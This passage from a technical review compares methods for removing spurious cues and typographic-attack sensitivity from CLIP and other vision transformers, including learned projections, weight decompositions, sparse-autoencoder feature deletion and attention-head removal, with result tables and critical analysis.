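The methods above keep the axes that principal component analysis produces. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, instead trained a projection to remove written words. CLIP turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of class names. The researchers had reason to think that reading was at least partly separate from understanding, because CLIP could match a picture of a nonsense string to the correct one of 20,000 text strings 62% of the time.

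They copied ImageNet photographs and printed a random word on each copy, using nonsense strings for half of them. They then trained a matrix W to reduce each embedding from 512 numbers to 256. The training pulled the embedding of each copy towards the embeddings of the original photograph and its class name, and pushed apart embeddings that matched because of the printed word. A penalty, ‖I − WWᵀ‖, kept the 256 new axes nearly perpendicular and close to unit length, so that W mostly selected part of the space without distorting it.

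| Model | Photographs without added text | Photographs with a random word |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.72% | 33.04% |
| With the projection | 50.37% | 40.62% |
| With a projection trained without the right-angle penalty | 12.89% | 9.40% |

The projection gained 7.6 points on lettered photographs, or 32% of the gap, and lost 6.4 points on ordinary ones. The gap between the two kinds of photograph shrank from 23.7 points to 9.8, but nearly half of that reduction came from doing worse on ordinary photographs, so the smaller gap is a misleading measure of the repair.

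The projection reduced CLIP's ability to read much more than it reduced its errors. Before the projection, CLIP matched a photograph with a real word printed on it to a plain image of that word 98.9% of the time, out of 20,258 candidates. Afterwards the rate was 9.1%, which is still far above chance. Printing a word on a photograph still lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. Some of this loss may come from letters covering the object, which no change to the embedding can undo. A control with meaningless marks would separate the effect of covering the object from the effect of reading the word.

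Materzyńska and colleagues also trained the opposite projection, which keeps the text and discards the rest, and it worked best for recognizing text with 64 dimensions. Written words therefore occupy many directions in CLIP, and removing a single "text direction" would leave most of them in place. The projection acts only on the final embedding, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) points out that it doesn't locate the parts of the network that recognize written words.

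### Directions written into CLIP's weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, find directions without running a set of images through the model. They look at the attention heads, the components of a transformer that select image patches and copy information from them. A matrix W determines what each head copies, and singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

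W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each part measures how far its input points along uᵢ, multiplies that amount by σᵢ, and writes the result along vᵢ. Setting one σᵢ to zero removes that part and leaves the head's other 63 in place.

The CLIP model that Gentile and colleagues used has 16 heads in each of its last four layers, for a total of 4,096 paths. An algorithm describes each path's output direction as a combination of five phrases from a dictionary of 1.35 million, favoring phrases that fit both the direction and each other. One path, for example, was described as "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, then scored each description from 1 to 5 for how closely it related to backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues set σ to zero for every path with a score of 3 or more.

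| Edit to CLIP | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random paths, same number | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Paths judged to be about background | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Both overall and worst-group accuracy rose, and the random control rules out a general benefit from removing paths. The result is close to what Chen and colleagues achieved with transcoder features. But worst-group accuracy is still 12 points below overall accuracy. Removing whole heads did nearly as well, although that comparison also changes the method for choosing what to remove, so it doesn't isolate the effect of finer edits.

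The method needs almost no data. Gentile and colleagues use the average embedding of a large image collection to align the directions with the phrases, but they need no labels or pictures of birds. However, the engineer has to be able to name the cue, and the descriptions have to be right. The descriptions fit the directions less well in earlier layers, and even 50 phrases don't reproduce every direction perfectly.

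A method that works on backgrounds may not work on other concepts. The same researchers tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual material, and for some paths they reversed the sign of the contribution instead of deleting it. When the query was an unsafe picture, the right safe caption appeared among the top ten results in 40.4% of searches, up only slightly from 38.9%.

### Deleting a learned feature

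A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. For activations *x*, it computes

*x* = f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + fₘnₘ + *b* + error

Each *n* is a fixed direction, each *f* is its strength in the current image, *b* is a constant, and most of the *f*s are zero or small. Setting a feature's *f* to zero deletes it. Unlike principal components, these directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be many more of them than units. This suits a layer that stores more features than it has units.

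*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares how well features and units explain a model's answers. The researchers kept only the most important features in each layer, set the rest to their median values and measured how much of the class score remained. They did the same with units and averaged the results over different numbers of kept components. In a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, the features preserved 94.1% of the score and the units 61.4%. For CLIP, the figures were 82.3% and 32.4%. One feature can affect every unit in a layer, so keeping ten features and keeping ten units are not edits of the same size. Still, an engineer has fewer things to examine when a class score depends on a few features.

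The graffiti feature behind "freight car" is one of these. In the transformer, features for graffiti, containers and wheels in one layer feed a freight-car feature in the next. The researchers found one spurious feature in each of seven ImageNet classes and deleted it. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, closing 34% of the gap to a perfect score of 1, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class, reached an AUC of 0.917. Both gains are far larger than SpuFix's gains on most models in the table above. The seven classes were already known to have strong spurious cues, so they may be easier to repair than most.

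### Features and units compared on the same task

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, deleted features and units by the same rule. They trained autoencoders on each of the 12 layers of a CLIP model, expanding 768 numbers per patch into 49,152 features. They then selected every feature whose average activation on images with the cue exceeded its average on images without it by at least a threshold τ:

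average of fⱼ with cue > average of fⱼ without cue + τ

They tried many values of τ on validation images and kept the one that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy. A looser version allowed the other groups to lose up to 4% if the worst group gained. For CelebA, they reversed the usual task, so that the model had to recognise gender and blond hair was the cue. The table shows worst-group accuracy in whichever layer gave the best result:

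| Edit | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Units deleted | 78.89% | 22.43% |
| Features deleted | 81.11% | 24.61% |
| Features deleted, looser version | 86.67% | 36.6% |

Deleting features helped more than deleting units, but neither helped much under the strict rule. The CelebA figures are all multiples of 1/180, so the worst group probably has 180 pictures, and the gain of 3.3 points would be six pictures. The researchers also chose the best of several autoencoders for each layer, but each layer had only one set of units to try. On Waterbirds, deleting units left worst-group accuracy at exactly 22.43% in all 12 layers. Perhaps deleting units never improved the validation results, so the search ended with few or none deleted.

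The looser rule produced much larger gains on both tasks, so much of the cue's influence seems to lie in features that also help other groups. On Waterbirds, the model still misclassified nearly two thirds of the images in the worst group. Gentile and colleagues got far better results on the same dataset, but they used a different CLIP model, chose directions by meaning and edited four layers at once, whereas Joseph and colleagues edited one layer at a time.

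For typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues compared photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with copies that had a misleading word added. They selected features in the last layer by the same rule, then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected feature's direction. This produced 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Deleting them lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

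They tested the edit on three sets of photographs with misleading text. One, RTA-100, comes from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) and contains 1,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. Another, from Materzyńska and colleagues, has 180 photographs of 20 objects. They compared the edit with Defense-Prefix, the 2023 paper's method, which leaves the vision model unchanged and places a learned token before each class name.

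| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features deleted | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Deleting features gains 4 to 25 points. On the last set, combining the two methods works better than either alone, so each must leave errors that the other can correct. The images are real photographs with no text-free versions, so there is no way to calculate what share of the damage the edit repaired. The comparison also doesn't include deleting units, so it doesn't show whether features are a better target than units for printed words.

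Joseph and colleagues' broader measurements suggest that features are better than units mainly because there are more of them. When they amplified individual features or units in the last layer, a quarter of the features gave control over about 550 of 5,000 concepts, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the units. But the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has units, and a similar share of each, around 10 to 15%, could steer the output.

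### Why removing a direction can leave part of the cue

An engineer has to estimate a cue's direction from examples. If the estimate is 20° off, removing it leaves sin 20° = 34% of the shift in activations that the cue causes. One source of error is that the cue and the object often appear together, so the difference in average activations between images with and without the cue partly reflects the object. When the cue is a printed word, comparing the same photographs with and without the word avoids this error.

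The features a method preserves also depend on the examples it is given. With only 25 or 50 clean images per class, Linhardt and colleagues' pruning tended to lower clean accuracy because the sample didn't cover all the useful features. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that when an autoencoder reconstructs a new set of images poorly, its features become unreliable and editing them can make the model worse. The paper proposes measuring the reconstruction error and leaving the model unedited when the error is too high.

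Gentile and colleagues mention two further problems with autoencoders. Training on similar data can produce quite different dictionaries, and a general feature may fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. An engineer who deletes a feature for "printed text" might therefore leave in place a separate feature for stop signs or shop names. Joseph and colleagues' step of adding features with similar directions could find some of these remaining features.

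Even with a perfect estimate, removing the cue's direction also removes part of the object's signal if the two directions overlap. If their cosine is 0.6, the object's signal shrinks to √(1 − 0.6²) = 80% of its original length. Sparing everything the object uses has the opposite problem, because it leaves part of the cue in place. In the example with two mixed units, suppose the tag now raises the first unit by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Half of this change is in the sum of the units, which the rule protects because horses use it, so the tag's contribution to the score falls only from 1.6 to 0.99.

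Removing a cue may also require removing more than one direction. Suppose the word "truck" changes two activations by (1, 1) and the word "apple" changes them by (1, −1). The average change is (1, 0), which indicates that the picture contains text. If an engineer removes that direction, the second activation still changes by +1 for "truck" and −1 for "apple". The model no longer detects text in general, but it still distinguishes the two words, and it is misled by the specific word. The engineer would have to remove both directions, and with a large vocabulary probably dozens, each of which may overlap with core features.

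Removing a direction is a linear operation, but networks also combine features nonlinearly. Subtracting a direction can't restore what is lost when a unit switches from responding to the core feature to responding to the cue, as some units in Le and colleagues' skin classifier seemed to do. An engineer would have to intervene in an earlier layer, before the two signals interact.

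## Removing the attention heads that read text in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues made CLIP less sensitive to misleading words by deleting 495 learned features. Other researchers remove whole attention heads. A head is a larger component than a feature or a unit, but even a large vision transformer has only a few hundred heads, so an engineer can test them one at a time.

### How heads write into the class token

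A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't belong to any part of the image. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token on its own. After the last layer, CLIP converts the class token into the embedding that it compares with the class names, and ignores the patch tokens. A printed word can therefore change the answer only if attention heads carry information about it from the patch tokens to the class token.

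Each head adds the following to the class token:

head output = W · (α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N)

Here z₀ is the class token, z₁ to z_N are the patch tokens, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The α's are the attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the head's output. The final class token is the sum of what the heads and MLPs have added to it, apart from a rescaling step.

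*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this sum to measure each component's direct contribution. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-L, a mid-sized CLIP model, only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large direct effect. Earlier layers still matter indirectly, because later heads use their outputs.

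### An early test on backgrounds

Gandelsman and colleagues then labelled the heads in those four layers. For each head, an algorithm searched 3,498 sentences for the one whose embedding accounted for the most variation in the head's output, subtracted that variation and repeated the search. The top five sentences for one head all described photographs containing a letter of the alphabet. Other heads had labels about colours, places or numbers of objects.

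To reduce the effect of backgrounds on Waterbirds, the researchers picked out the heads with labels about places and replaced their direct contributions with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads and kept the best result of five attempts. All figures are percentages:

| CLIP model | Worst group, original | Worst group, random heads removed | Worst group, place heads removed | Overall, before → after |
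|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

The gain of 25 points in ViT-L is large, but the best random set of heads gained 10. ViT-H, the largest of the three models, improved least. Its accuracy on waterbirds over water also fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, as one would expect after removing a cue that predicts the correct label for those images.

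A person had to read the labels and decide which heads to remove, and many heads had no clear role. One head in ViT-L had labels about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) later sorted heads on Waterbirds into those for the bird, those for the background and those for both, so heads can mix features as units can.

### Where CLIP starts to read

In *Dyslexify*, Lorenz Hufe and colleagues applied head removal to printed text. They printed a wrong class name at a random position on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on the class token after every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word.

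The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, improved sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% accuracy by the last layer in all tested models. Attention layers tended to raise the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tended to lower it. High probe accuracy shows that the class token contains the word, but not that CLIP's answer depends on it.

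To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained almost none. For each head they computed a typographic attention score:

T = sum over images of (class token's attention to text patches / its attention to all patches)

The text covered the lowest two of the 14 rows of patches, so a head that attended equally to every patch would place 2/14, or about 14%, of its attention there. Most heads in ViT-B showed no particular preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. These were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's performance began to rise steeply only after the layers that contained them.

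The highest-scoring head in ViT-B also reacts to whether an image contains any text. Through this head, the class token attends more to the patches when text is present and more to itself otherwise. Some ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs also produced high attention to the patches, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags.

### Choosing which heads to remove

The score provides only an order for testing. The selection works as follows:

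1. Take the head with the highest score among those not yet tested and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
2. Measure accuracy on the ImageNet-100 training photographs, with and without misleading words.
3. If accuracy on the lettered photographs has not risen, restore the head and go on to the next. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
4. If the head helps but accuracy on the clean photographs is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, stop without removing it. Otherwise leave it out and continue.

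This procedure avoids two weaknesses of the ResNet-18 experiment, which used validation images with truthful names to decide both the order in which to delete units and when to stop. Here, a head stays removed only if removing it helps on images with misleading names. The edit is also narrower than deleting a unit, because the head still writes to the patch tokens.

The search removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and, according to Hufe and colleagues, 29 of 288 in ViT-L. A total of 288 implies 12 heads in each of ViT-L's 24 layers, but Gandelsman and colleagues list 16 per layer, which would make 384. Either the total of 288 is wrong and the search removed about 8% of the heads rather than 10%, or the search skipped a quarter of the heads.

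### Results on photographs with handwritten notes

The researchers tested the edited models on the same three collections of photographs as Joseph and colleagues: RTA-100, Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 pictures (called Disentangling from here on) and PAINT, which has 110. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after removing heads:

| Model | Heads removed | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
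|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 58.2 → 72.7 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 49.1 → 70.9 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 55.5 → 71.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 47.3 → 69.1 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

The search used only computer-printed words, but every model improved on every collection, so the heads also respond to handwriting. The gain on Disentangling ranges from 9 points in ViT-g to 31 in ViT-B.

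The printed version of ImageNet-100 shows what share of the lost accuracy the edit restored, which these photographs again can't show. In ViT-L, misleading words lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 51.9%, and removing the heads raised it to 72.2%, restoring 73% of the loss. The share is 72% or 73% in ViT-B, ViT-H and ViT-bigG, and 60% in ViT-g. Deleting text units from the ResNet-18 restored at most 44% of its loss.

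The one-point limit applies only to the images used in the search. ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a collection of aircraft images and 1.2 on a collection of food images. The edit also makes CLIP worse at reading. The next section reports how much worse and compares the edit with blurring the text.

### Changing the class names instead

Hufe and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix, a learned token placed before the class name in phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, training adjusts only this token's embedding. One part of the loss rewards correct answers on pictures with misleading text. The other part, which has three times the weight, penalises the token for changing the model's answers on clean pictures.

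In the original tests on a smaller CLIP model, the prefix raised average accuracy on ten image collections with printed words from 34.6% to 44.2%. Accuracy without the words was 61.6%, so the prefix closed 36% of the gap. It helped more on real photographs with notes, raising accuracy from 46.8% to 64.5%. A retraining method called PAINT trains the image model on pictures containing words, then averages the new weights with the old ones. It did better than the prefix on printed words, at 49.9%, but worse on real notes, at 55.0%, which suggests that the retrained model had partly adapted to the look of printed text.

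On ViT-L, removing heads did better than the prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and on the PAINT photographs (76.4% against 71.8%), but much worse on Disentangling (60.6% against 82.8%). ViT-L is a poor model for this comparison because removing heads improved its Disentangling result unusually little. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on all five models in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, and the averages on Disentangling were almost equal, at 67.8% for the prefix and 67.6% for head removal.

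A prefix is easy to remove, and it leaves the image model able to read text. But it helps only when a system compares images with class names. It would not protect an engineer who uses CLIP's image embeddings for something else, such as finding similar pictures.

### A test on skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also edited WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L that other researchers had adapted to diagnose skin lesions. They printed misleading diagnoses on photographs from four collections and repeated the search for heads on one of them, ISIC2019. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

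| Collection | No text, before → after | Misleading text, before → after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 → 77.5 | 55.2 → 70.9 | 70% |
| Melanoma | 84.1 → 84.4 | 62.1 → 81.4 | 88% |
| BCN20k | 32.0 → 32.5 | 19.7 → 26.5 | 55% |
| HAM10k | 35.7 → 40.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 | 31% |

The repair worked best when the model only had to distinguish benign from malignant lesions. It was weaker on BCN20k and HAM10k, which have eight and seven diagnoses. The researchers had used the benign-or-malignant task to choose which heads to remove, which may explain part of the difference. ISIC2019 includes photographs from BCN20k and HAM10k, so the last two rows are not fully independent tests.

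It is unclear why removing text heads raised accuracy by 4.5 points on HAM10k images with no added text. The photographs may contain rulers or other markings that mislead the model, or the heads may have been unhelpful for an unrelated reason.

### Scoring what a head passes on

A head can attend to a word without passing on anything about its letters, for example by copying only the colour of the sign. The typographic attention score measures only where a head attends, so it can't distinguish such a head from one that passes on information about the letters. Liu and colleagues published two methods in 2026 that also take account of what the head passes on. The first, published in July, uses random directions. The second, published in November in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trains a separate dictionary of features for each head.

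The dictionaries resemble the sparse autoencoders of the previous section, except that each feature uses the output of only one head. In ViT-B, each head outputs 64 numbers and has a dictionary of 1,024 features. Only the 128 strongest features across all the heads in a layer stay active at once. The researchers trained dictionaries for the last fifth of each model's layers and calculated two scores for each feature.

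The Clarity Score measures the similarity of the images that most activate a feature. It is the average cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings, over all pairs of images. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because all its top images show Siamese cats. A feature for lettering might respond to a shop sign, a book cover and a watermark, which have little else in common, so its score is low. A head counts as a text head if its average score is at least one standard deviation below the average for its layer. This method needs neither labels nor images with added text.

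The text attribution score needs images with words printed in known places. Write *g*ⱼ for how strongly the content of patch *j* matches the feature and *a*ⱼ for the attention that the patch receives. The feature's activation is *b* = Σ *a*ⱼ*g*ⱼ, and the effect of slightly raising the head's preference for patch *j* is

effect(*j*) = *a*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ − *b*)

Take an invented image with three patches:

| Patch | Attention *a* | Match *g* | Effect |
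|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 × (3 − 2.2) = 0.32 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 × (2.5 − 2.2) = 0.12 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (0 − 2.2) = −0.44 |

Here *b* is 2.2. The method replaces negative effects with zero, then averages the effects separately for text patches and other patches. This gives 0.32 for the text and (0.12 + 0) / 2 = 0.06 for the others, so the normalised score is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06) = 0.84. The feature depends more on the word than on the wheel, although both receive the same attention.

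In ViT-B, ranking the heads with scrambled letters gave almost the same order as ranking them with real words, with a correlation of 0.98. These heads therefore seem to detect the look of writing, whether or not it spells anything. Even a plain border gave a fairly similar ranking, so some of ViT-B's "text heads" may respond to borders in general.

### Redirecting attention

In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues set the class token's attention to itself to 1 and its attention to every patch to 0, rather than setting the heads to zero. Each head then copies only from the class token. Hufe and colleagues had already tested weaker versions of this change and found that the probability of the printed word fell as attention to the class token rose. The head they examined in ViT-B also attends more to the class token when there is no text, so redirecting attention probably disturbs later layers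 less than setting the head to zero would.

The table gives the average accuracy of the five CLIP models in per cent. For the last collection, an image-editing program added words to ImageNet photographs as neon signs, billboards, speech balloons and similar objects. "Adaptive" versions redirect attention only in some images, as explained below.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Words added to the scene |
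|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution, adaptive | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

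Removing the heads chosen by Clarity Score raised accuracy on Disentangling from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.0 point. Choosing heads by the text attribution score worked slightly better on the other three collections. Both methods also made CLIP predict the written word less often.

The new methods' lead over the older ones on Disentangling is less certain than it looks, because the two groups were apparently scored on different sets of photographs. In the results for individual models, the new methods' accuracies are multiples of 1/160, while those of Defense-Prefix and *Dyslexify* are multiples of 1/180. The July paper allows a better comparison, because all its results on this collection are consistent with 180 photographs. There, the random-direction method averaged 78.7%, about 11 points more than either older method. On the other collections, the newer methods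 lead *Dyslexify* by smaller margins, and part of that lead comes from giving *Dyslexify* less data. With the full ImageNet-100 training set, *Dyslexify* reached 68.5% on RTA-100 and 72.2% on PAINT.

The November paper includes a random-removal control, which the ResNet-18 experiment lacked. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set and from the same late layers. On the photographs with words added to the scene, removing a random set changed accuracy by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Removing the heads chosen by Clarity Score raised accuracy by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. On clean images, random removal lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, far more than removing the selected heads did.

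A simpler search may do just as well if the engineer has images with text in known places. The researchers removed each head alone and compared the resulting gain with the head's score. In ViT-B, the correlation was 0.65 for a gradient measure that used no dictionary and 0.57 for text attribution with dictionaries. The Clarity Score reached 0.71 with separate dictionaries, but only 0.49 with an ordinary dictionary for the whole layer. Separate dictionaries are therefore most useful to an engineer who has no images with text in known places.

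### Acting only when a head fires strongly

Redirecting attention in every image affects many pictures that contain no text. The adaptive version first records how much each selected head usually adds to the class token on text-free photographs. Let φ be the length of the head's contribution in a new image, and let μ and σ be its average and standard deviation on the text-free ones. The method redirects the head's attention only if

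(φ − μ) / σ > θ

Suppose a head's contribution has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold θ is 1. A contribution of 13 triggers the change, but a contribution of 11 does not. The researchers chose θ separately for each model, using half of the photographs with words added to the scene, so this step does require images with misleading text.

With heads chosen by Clarity Score, the adaptive version reduced the average accuracy loss on clean images from 1.0 point to 0.2. Much of this improvement comes from ViT-bigG, which lost 3.3 points with the fixed version and 0.4 with the adaptive one. The other four models lost less than a point even with the fixed version. But accuracy fell by 5.6 points on Disentangling and by 2.2 on RTA-100, presumably because some misleading words did not activate the heads strongly enough.

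The break-even calculation used earlier for deleting text units also applies here, with an extra clean loss of 0.8 points for the fixed version. With the RTA-100 figures, the fixed version is better overall when the share *q* of misleading images satisfies

2.2*q* > 0.8(1 − *q*)

that is, when *q* exceeds about 27%. With the Disentangling figures, the threshold is 12.5%. Most photo collections fall well below both, so the adaptive version would suit them better.

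### Why heads may be easier to separate than units

Attention heads have the advantage of handling location explicitly. A printed word occupies a few image patches, so an engineer can identify a text head by its attention to them. The engineer can then block that attention without changing how the head would respond to other input. A convolutional unit applies the same filter everywhere and has no separate setting for where it takes information from.

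The class token is also a bottleneck. Information about text can reach it only through attention heads, while a text unit in an early convolutional layer can affect the answer through many later units. Removing heads works much less well without this bottleneck. Liu and colleagues also removed text heads from the image encoders of multimodal language models, which pass all the patch tokens to the language model. On the easiest of three sets of questions about pictures with misleading text, this improved Google's Gemma-3 12B from 50.7% to 51.7%, but removing the same number of random heads gave 51.8%. Hufe and colleagues had warned that their method might be of limited use in such systems because the language model receives all the patch tokens.

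Liu and colleagues give a more theoretical argument in their July paper. Each head works with a small part of the model's internal space, so it should contain fewer unrelated features that could be confused with text. They tested this idea by drawing random directions within each head and looking for ones that respond mainly to text. If a random direction isolates the text feature with probability *p*, the number of directions needed to find at least one with probability P is

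K ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − *p*)

A 99% chance of success requires about 460 directions if *p* is 1% and about 4,600 if *p* is 0.1%. The researchers drew 16 directions for every dimension, or 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions. Their derivation shows that *p* rises as interference from other features falls. They assume without proof that a head has less interference than the whole layer, but the search worked in practice. In ViT-H, removing 15 heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.3%. Removing 24 gave 75.9% and removing 4 gave 66.5%, so the exact number matters little as long as it isn't too small.

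Attention heads still have the problems of mixing and duplication to some extent. At least eight heads in ViT-B are involved in reading text, and they contribute unequally. In one photograph, a head in the tenth layer picked out the word "cauliflower", while one in the eleventh only partly covered it. In another photograph, the eleventh-layer head found the word "pot" and the tenth-layer head did not. An engineer who tested only one of these photographs might have kept a head that reads the text in the other.

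No experiment has removed both heads and units from the same model to compare them on printed text. *Dyslexify* closed a larger share of the gap than the ResNet-18 experiment did, but the difference could come from the design of transformers, CLIP's training or a better way of choosing what to remove.

### Classifiers that picked up text by accident

CLIP's training rewarded reading in general, but a classifier that learns to recognize a few printed words by accident may never develop general components for reading text. The ResNet-18 also has no attention heads to remove.

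Later training seems to affect how easily a printed word can be read from a CLIP model's class token. Hufe and colleagues found that this was easier in a version adapted to X-rays than in the one adapted to skin lesions. They suggest this is because X-rays often carry markers such as an "R" for the right side.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) comes closest to testing an accidental cue. The researchers ran ViT-Base, a transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs instead of captions, on 200 chest X-rays, many with text stamped in a corner. One head placed up to 34.6% of its attention on a single patch of text. In 62% of the images, its average attention to the top left corner was more than twice its attention to the centre. Replacing the corner with realistic tissue texture reduced attention to it in 158 of the 200 images. But a plain grey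 square there drew even more of the head's attention, so the head probably detects contrast rather than writing.

Removing this head from a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed the diagnosis in 4.9% of the images where the head had attended to the corner and in 5.2% of the others. Removing two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. The effect was therefore no greater on the images where the head had attended to the text.

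Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text signal is spread over many other components. Their results would fit equally well if the classifier hardly used the text. They counted how many diagnoses changed, not how many were correct, and never tested X-rays with misleading stamps. They also chose the two extra heads for having concentrated attention, not for attending to text. The "fishing" units in the satellite classifier were a similar case.

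Two steps in the newer CLIP methods would also need changing for an ordinary classifier. The first is searching only the last fifth of the layers, which might miss an accidental cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that a small vision transformer encoded an added digit mostly in the second and third of its six blocks. The other step is the Clarity Score, which relies on the images for a text feature having little in common. When Liu and colleagues added words from a list of only five to their images, the score's correlation with the effect of removing heads fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B. CLIP's embeddings grouped pictures with the same word together, which made the text features look like object features. A training set with ten printed class names would probably cause the same problem. Using DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, to compare the images kept the correlation at 0.59.

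## Measuring the sensitivity that remains after removal

Removing attention heads closed 60% to 73% of the gap that printed words caused in CLIP, while deleting text units closed at most 44% in a ResNet-18. These figures don't show why the remaining errors occur. The letters may still influence the answer, they may only hide part of the object, or the edit may have damaged the model. An engineer needs several measurements to distinguish these causes, because any single measurement can mislead.

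### Comparing the edit with blurred text

A clean photograph is an imperfect reference for a lettered one, since no edit to a model can restore the pixels that a word covers. A better reference keeps the covered area but makes the letters unreadable. An appendix to *Dyslexify* provides one. The researchers ran a text detector over their lettered ImageNet-100 photographs, heavily blurred every region it found, and tested the models with and without their text heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

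| Model | No word, original | Readable word, original | Readable word, heads removed | Blurred word, original | Blurred word, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ViT-g | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

Blurring closed more of the gap than removing heads did in all five models. In ViT-B it closed 79%, compared with 73% for head removal, and in ViT-g it closed 90%, compared with 60%. ViT-g could therefore have recovered at least 10.8 points more than it did with head removal.

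A more direct measurement from the table compares each model with itself on readable and blurred words. Blurring the word adds 21.6 points to the original ViT-B but only 1.0 point to the edited one, so head removal eliminated about 95% of the harm from readable letters. For the other edited models, blurring adds 2.1 points to ViT-L, 4.7 to ViT-H, 9.7 to ViT-g and 1.9 to ViT-bigG. These figures may be somewhat low, because any word the detector missed stayed readable in both conditions.

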